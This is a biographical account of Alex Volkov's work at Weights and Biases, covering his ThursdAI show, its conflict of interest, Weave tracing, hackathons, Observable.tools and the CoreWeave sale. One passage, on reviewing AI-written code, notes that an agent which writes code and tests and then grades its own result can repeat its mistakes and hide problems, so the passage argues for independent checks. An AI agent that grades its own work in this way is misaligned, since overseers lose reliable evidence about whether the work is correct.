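Weights and Biases hired Volkov in November 2023 for its growth team, which works to bring in new users. He announced the job the week before his show of 16 November, which fell in his first official week. He told MLOps Community that the company "eventually hired me because of the podcast". This is only his account, but it is believable, because he had never trained models for a living and the show put him in weekly contact with the developers the company wanted to reach.

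### What the company sells

Training a model takes many attempts, called runs, each with a different mix of data, code and settings. Without a record of them, a team may be unable to repeat a run or explain why it beat another. The company's main software keeps that record, tracking the settings, the code, the version of the data and the weights that result, according to the World Economic Forum's *Weights & Biases*, a short company profile. The software is free for personal and academic use, so people can learn it before an employer has to pay.

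A second product, Weave, is for programmers who build applications on language models, often models they didn't train themselves. *Weights & Biases*, a profile on the financial news site Risk.net, names OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA among the company's customers. In March 2025, Weights and Biases' *W&B being acquired by CoreWeave* put the total at more than a million engineers and over 1,400 businesses. Some of those businesses work on things unrelated to chatbots, and when Volkov announced the job, he mentioned drug trials, driverless cars and farm equipment that sprays only the weeds.

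He also wrote that most of his engineer friends had no idea what the company did, and that he had learned only a few months before. His friends built websites and applications, while the company had become known among people who train models. By 2023 a web programmer could build an AI product by sending requests to OpenAI's model, without training anything. Such a programmer had no use for the company's older software but might need Weave. That is probably why the company wanted Volkov, who had come to AI the same way. He saw the job as connecting application developers with machine-learning specialists.

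### The company's backing for ThursdAI

Volkov promised listeners that ThursdAI would continue every week, with stronger backing, and that he would add what he learned at work to the newsletter. Within three months he was describing the show as part of Weights and Biases. By March 2025 its public description began "From Weights & Biases", and he opened that month's first issue by giving his name and his employer's.

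The newsletter still carried requests for paid subscriptions in 2025 and 2026. How much the company contributes beyond his salary is unconfirmed, as is who owns the show's name and mailing list.

The show covers company news in a labelled segment, "This Week's Buzz". According to the chapter times in ThursdAI (2025), the segment took up almost 15 minutes of the 19 June 2025 show, which lasted about an hour and 40 minutes. The company had two products to launch that week, so the segment is probably shorter in most episodes.

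The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because Volkov reviews models made by his employer's customers. A harsh review could annoy OpenAI or Meta, and a favorable one could help Weights and Biases sell to them. He also can't compare Weave with competing products as an outsider would.

He has responded mainly by disclosing the connection, naming his employer and usually saying "we" when he talks about its products. Neither he nor the company appears to have published rules on what he may say about customers or competitors. Nobody appears to have publicly accused him of slanting a review. AI Engineer writes that his instincts "favor technical substance over marketing" and cites his challenges to implausible claims about how much text a model can handle, but it is not a neutral judge because Volkov speaks at its conferences.

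The other panellists can contradict him on air, but at least one of them has ties to the company too. In May 2026 Volkov told ThursdAI readers that they could meet his co-host Wolfram at the company's booth at a Vienna conference.

Weights and Biases sponsored the episode in which Volkov explained his hiring, and Brinkmann interrupted the interview to advertise the company's free course on training language models.

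### Teaching developers to test their applications

Much of Volkov's teaching has been about tracing and evaluation, the two things Weave does. A trace is a record of every step an application took to produce an answer. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a company's software by searching the documentation, sending a few passages to a language model with the question, and returning what the model writes. If the answer is wrong, the developer can use the trace to check whether the search found the wrong page or the model misread the right one.

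To evaluate an application, the developer collects a set of questions, runs the application on all of them, and scores the answers. After any change, the developer runs the same set again to see whether the scores went up or down.

AI Engineer's *AI in production*, the description of a workshop Volkov taught, covers three ways of scoring a language model's answers. A program can check simple things, such as whether an answer contains a required link. People can read the answers, but this is slow. A second language model can judge thousands of answers quickly, but it has its own biases, so Volkov teaches developers to check the judge as well. He had already given a talk called "Judging LLMs" in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *Weights & Biases*, a list of the company's talks. He also advises developers to improve their prompts and their search before they pay to train a model further.

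His most detailed example came from his own team, which put aside its other work for a week in December 2023, a month after he joined, to build tools with language models. One colleague, Bharat, improved a documentation bot that was already answering users' questions on Discord and Slack. Most of the others started new projects, so the team could compare a week-old bot with one that had real users.

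Getting a bot to look as if it worked was easy, Volkov told MLOps Community. A developer downloads the documentation, cuts it into pieces and turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The bot then finds the pieces whose numbers are closest to those of the question and gives them to the model. The team found the later work harder:

- **Feedback.** Users need a button to mark an answer as good or bad, and somebody has to persuade them to press it. The bot must also store each question and answer, because these become the questions for later evaluations. Most people leave this out of a first version.
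- **Updates.** Documentation changes, and a bot with an old copy will confidently give answers that used to be right. Bharat's bot reloaded its documentation, translations and code every week and sent him a report of what had changed.
- **Automatic evaluation.** With enough marked answers, the team could have a language model score new ones. It could then replace one part, such as GPT-4 or the embedding model, and find out whether the bot had improved. OpenAI had just released new embedding models, and without such a test the team would have had to take their quality on trust.
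- **Speed.** Most documentation sites have a search box, and people will go back to it if the bot keeps them waiting.

Speed mattered less for another project from that week. A colleague named Thomas built a bot that translated the documentation whenever somebody proposed a change to it. Nobody was waiting for the result, so the bot could use a slower, cheaper model or go over the same text several times. Volkov advised working out who the user is before deciding what to optimise.

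Volkov's Visual Weather GPT, a small add-on for ChatGPT, looked up a city's weather and drew a picture of it. This took a while, so he made it write a poem first to give people something to read while they waited. He said that, if anything, this made the whole process slower, but it felt faster.

These lessons are sensible, though Volkov gave no user numbers or scores to show how much each one helped. His colleagues had built what he described. His part was to understand their work and explain it, and he had gone live with some of the team to do so the day before the interview. He told Brinkmann that he still wrote code for fun and for demonstrations.

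### The hackathons

Hackathons are a more direct way to get developers to try Weave. The company held its first WeaveHacks in San Francisco on 12 and 13 July 2025, with a robot dog as the main prize. More than 200 people came from across the United States, according to the company's own pages for two later events, which give the only attendance figure available for the series.

The second WeaveHacks followed on 11 and 12 October, with Google Cloud as partner, according to Weights and Biases' *WeaveHacks 2*. Its theme was self-improving agents, and the company reused it for the third, on 31 January and 1 February 2026. Cerebral Valley's *WeaveHacks 3*, the page where teams submitted their projects, names Volkov as the host.

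According to Weights and Biases' *WeaveHacks 3*, people applied for a place, and those who could show something they had already built had priority. Work began at 11:15 on Saturday morning, and teams had to submit by 1:30 on Sunday afternoon. The judges included founders, engineers and a YouTuber with more than 500,000 subscribers. The winners got the robot dog, worth about $4,000, and $2,000 in cash.

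The company also offered $1,000 and an electric scooter for each member of the team that made the best use of Weave. Most teams competing for it would have had to learn the product over the weekend, with the company's staff there to help. Other sponsors, such as the database company Redis, offered prizes on the same terms.

Volkov hosted the fourth event too, on 6 and 7 June 2026. According to Weights and Biases' *WeaveHacks 4*, the theme was getting many agents to work together, and five of the judges had won prizes at earlier events. OpenAI sponsored it for the first time, and each participant got $150 in credits to spend on models. To attract entrants, Volkov said the runners-up at the previous event had since raised millions for what they built, but he did not name the team.

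### Observable.tools and the limits of a trace

In 2025 Volkov took on a problem that Weave could not solve alone. Agents increasingly use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. An agent might use another company's tool to book a flight, for example. The developer's trace records the request and the reply, but not the steps in between, which run on the other company's computers. If the booking fails, the developer may not know why.

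Volkov started an initiative called Observable.tools to close this gap, and presented it at the AI Engineer World's Fair that year with Benjamin Eckel of the software company Dylibso. They proposed building on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. The agent gives each task an identification number and sends that number with every request. The outside tool records its own steps under the same number, so tracing software can join the two records. Volkov and Eckel used Weave to demonstrate tracing of MCP tools, but they meant the proposal to work in any programming language and with any company's tracing product.

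That openness also helps Weave's competitors. It made the proposal more likely to succeed, because outside toolmakers have little reason to write special code for one tracing company. They still have to do some work and be willing to let customers see part of what happens on their systems. It is unconfirmed how many have agreed to do so.

A year later, Weights and Biases launched its own MCP tool, which lets coding agents read the records of training runs. Volkov explained on ThursdAI that a single run with 300 measurements used to fill an agent's entire context window. With the new tool, the agent first checks what data is available and then retrieves only what it needs.

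### How much AI-written code to read

By 2026 Volkov was speaking about the broader question of whether engineers should still read the code that AI writes for them. At that year's World's Fair he presented what he called the Z/L Continuum, presumably named after two programmers with opposing views, Mario Zechner and Ryan Lopopolo. Zechner stresses careful review, while Lopopolo is happy to leave far more to agents.

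Volkov said that how closely people should review code depends on what could go wrong. According to AI Engineer, he wants them to look closely at code that handles logins, permissions, money or data that couldn't be restored. A change to the layout of a help page needs much less review. For such changes, he would rely on automated tests, traces and shadow deployment, in which the new version handles copies of real requests but users never see its answers. If a mistake still gets through, the engineers can go back to the previous version.

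These checks are of little use if the same agent controls all of them, because an agent that writes the code and tests and then grades the result may make the same mistake at each step. Volkov thinks this arrangement only hides the conflict, so the checking has to be independent. He also expects that as models improve, people will spend less time reading code and more time defining tasks and deciding what evidence a change needs.

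Engineers following this advice have to judge a change's risk before reading the code. A change that looks harmless can affect something important, and an engineer who misjudges the risk may skip the review that would have caught the problem. The advice also suits Volkov's employer, because teams that read less code need more traces and evaluations. That doesn't make it wrong, and he keeps close human review for the most dangerous changes.

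### The sale to CoreWeave

CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of GPUs, agreed to buy Weights and Biases in early March 2025. AIwire published the press release on 5 March as *CoreWeave to Acquire Weights & Biases, Expanding MLOps Capabilities* (2025). In the next day's newsletter, Volkov wrote that he was "yeah, still" from Weights & Biases and sent readers to the company segment for the news. The companies completed the sale on 5 May, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Completes Acquisition of Weights & Biases* (2025).

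CoreWeave already had the computers on which AI companies train and run models, and it wanted the software those companies use to manage the work. CoreWeave said the purchase would also bring it new customers and "actionable insight into AI's highest-impact uses across the industry". That gave customers who rented computers from other companies reason to worry, but both companies promised that the software would keep working with any provider. Weights and Biases also told customers in its March announcement that CoreWeave was "a small, fast moving organization" and not a giant, although CoreWeave went public later that month.

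The biggest change for Volkov was that his employer now had GPUs. On 19 June he told listeners that Weights and Biases had begun using CoreWeave's chips for an inference service, which runs open models for customers and charges them for use. The service is useful because the largest open models are too big for most people's computers. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has a trillion weights. It uses only 32 billion of them at a time, but the computer must keep all of them loaded.

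Weights and Biases offered Kimi K2 within three days of the model's release. Volkov wrote that the company's engineers worked through the weekend to do it, the same weekend as the first WeaveHacks. He said he had waited two and a half years to announce that "we're no longer GPU poor". He had been at the company for only 20 months, so he was probably counting from when he rented GPUs for Targum.

He promoted the launch by offering up to 20 people $50 each in credits. Entrants had to reply to the launch post on X with a phrase that included the show's name, which would also have helped more people see the post. He listed what users want from such a service, including speed and an uncompressed model, and said this one had "almost all of these", without saying what was missing.

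The inference service made the conflict of interest worse. Volkov mentioned in the same issue that he had been covering other companies' inference launches on the show, and now he was promoting a competitor. He also had a new reason to be enthusiastic about open models, since each popular one could bring his employer customers.

Volkov has not always kept promotion to the company segment. In June 2026 he recommended CoreWeave's service as "super fast and pretty cheap" in the middle of his review of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model from NVIDIA, which supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns shares in the company. Readers could tell the service was his own company's because he wrote "we launched", and he also criticized the model as "not the best thinker". But readers who skipped the company segment to avoid advertising would still have come across the recommendation.

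By then CoreWeave's name was also becoming more prominent. The segment's heading had become "CoreWeave and W&B updates", and in May Volkov opened an issue with the launch of CoreWeave Sandboxes, isolated computers where agents can run code without damaging anything else. The company named a later hackathon CoreWeave Hacks, though in *CoreWeave Hacks* Weights and Biases promised the same food and quality of judges as at WeaveHacks. It is unconfirmed whether Volkov was involved.

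### His roles in late 2026

The 2026 conference biography describes Volkov as the founder and host of ThursdAI and an AI evangelist at "Weights & Biases by CoreWeave", so he kept his title through the sale. In October 2026 his X profile listed the show and both companies. No later change is known.
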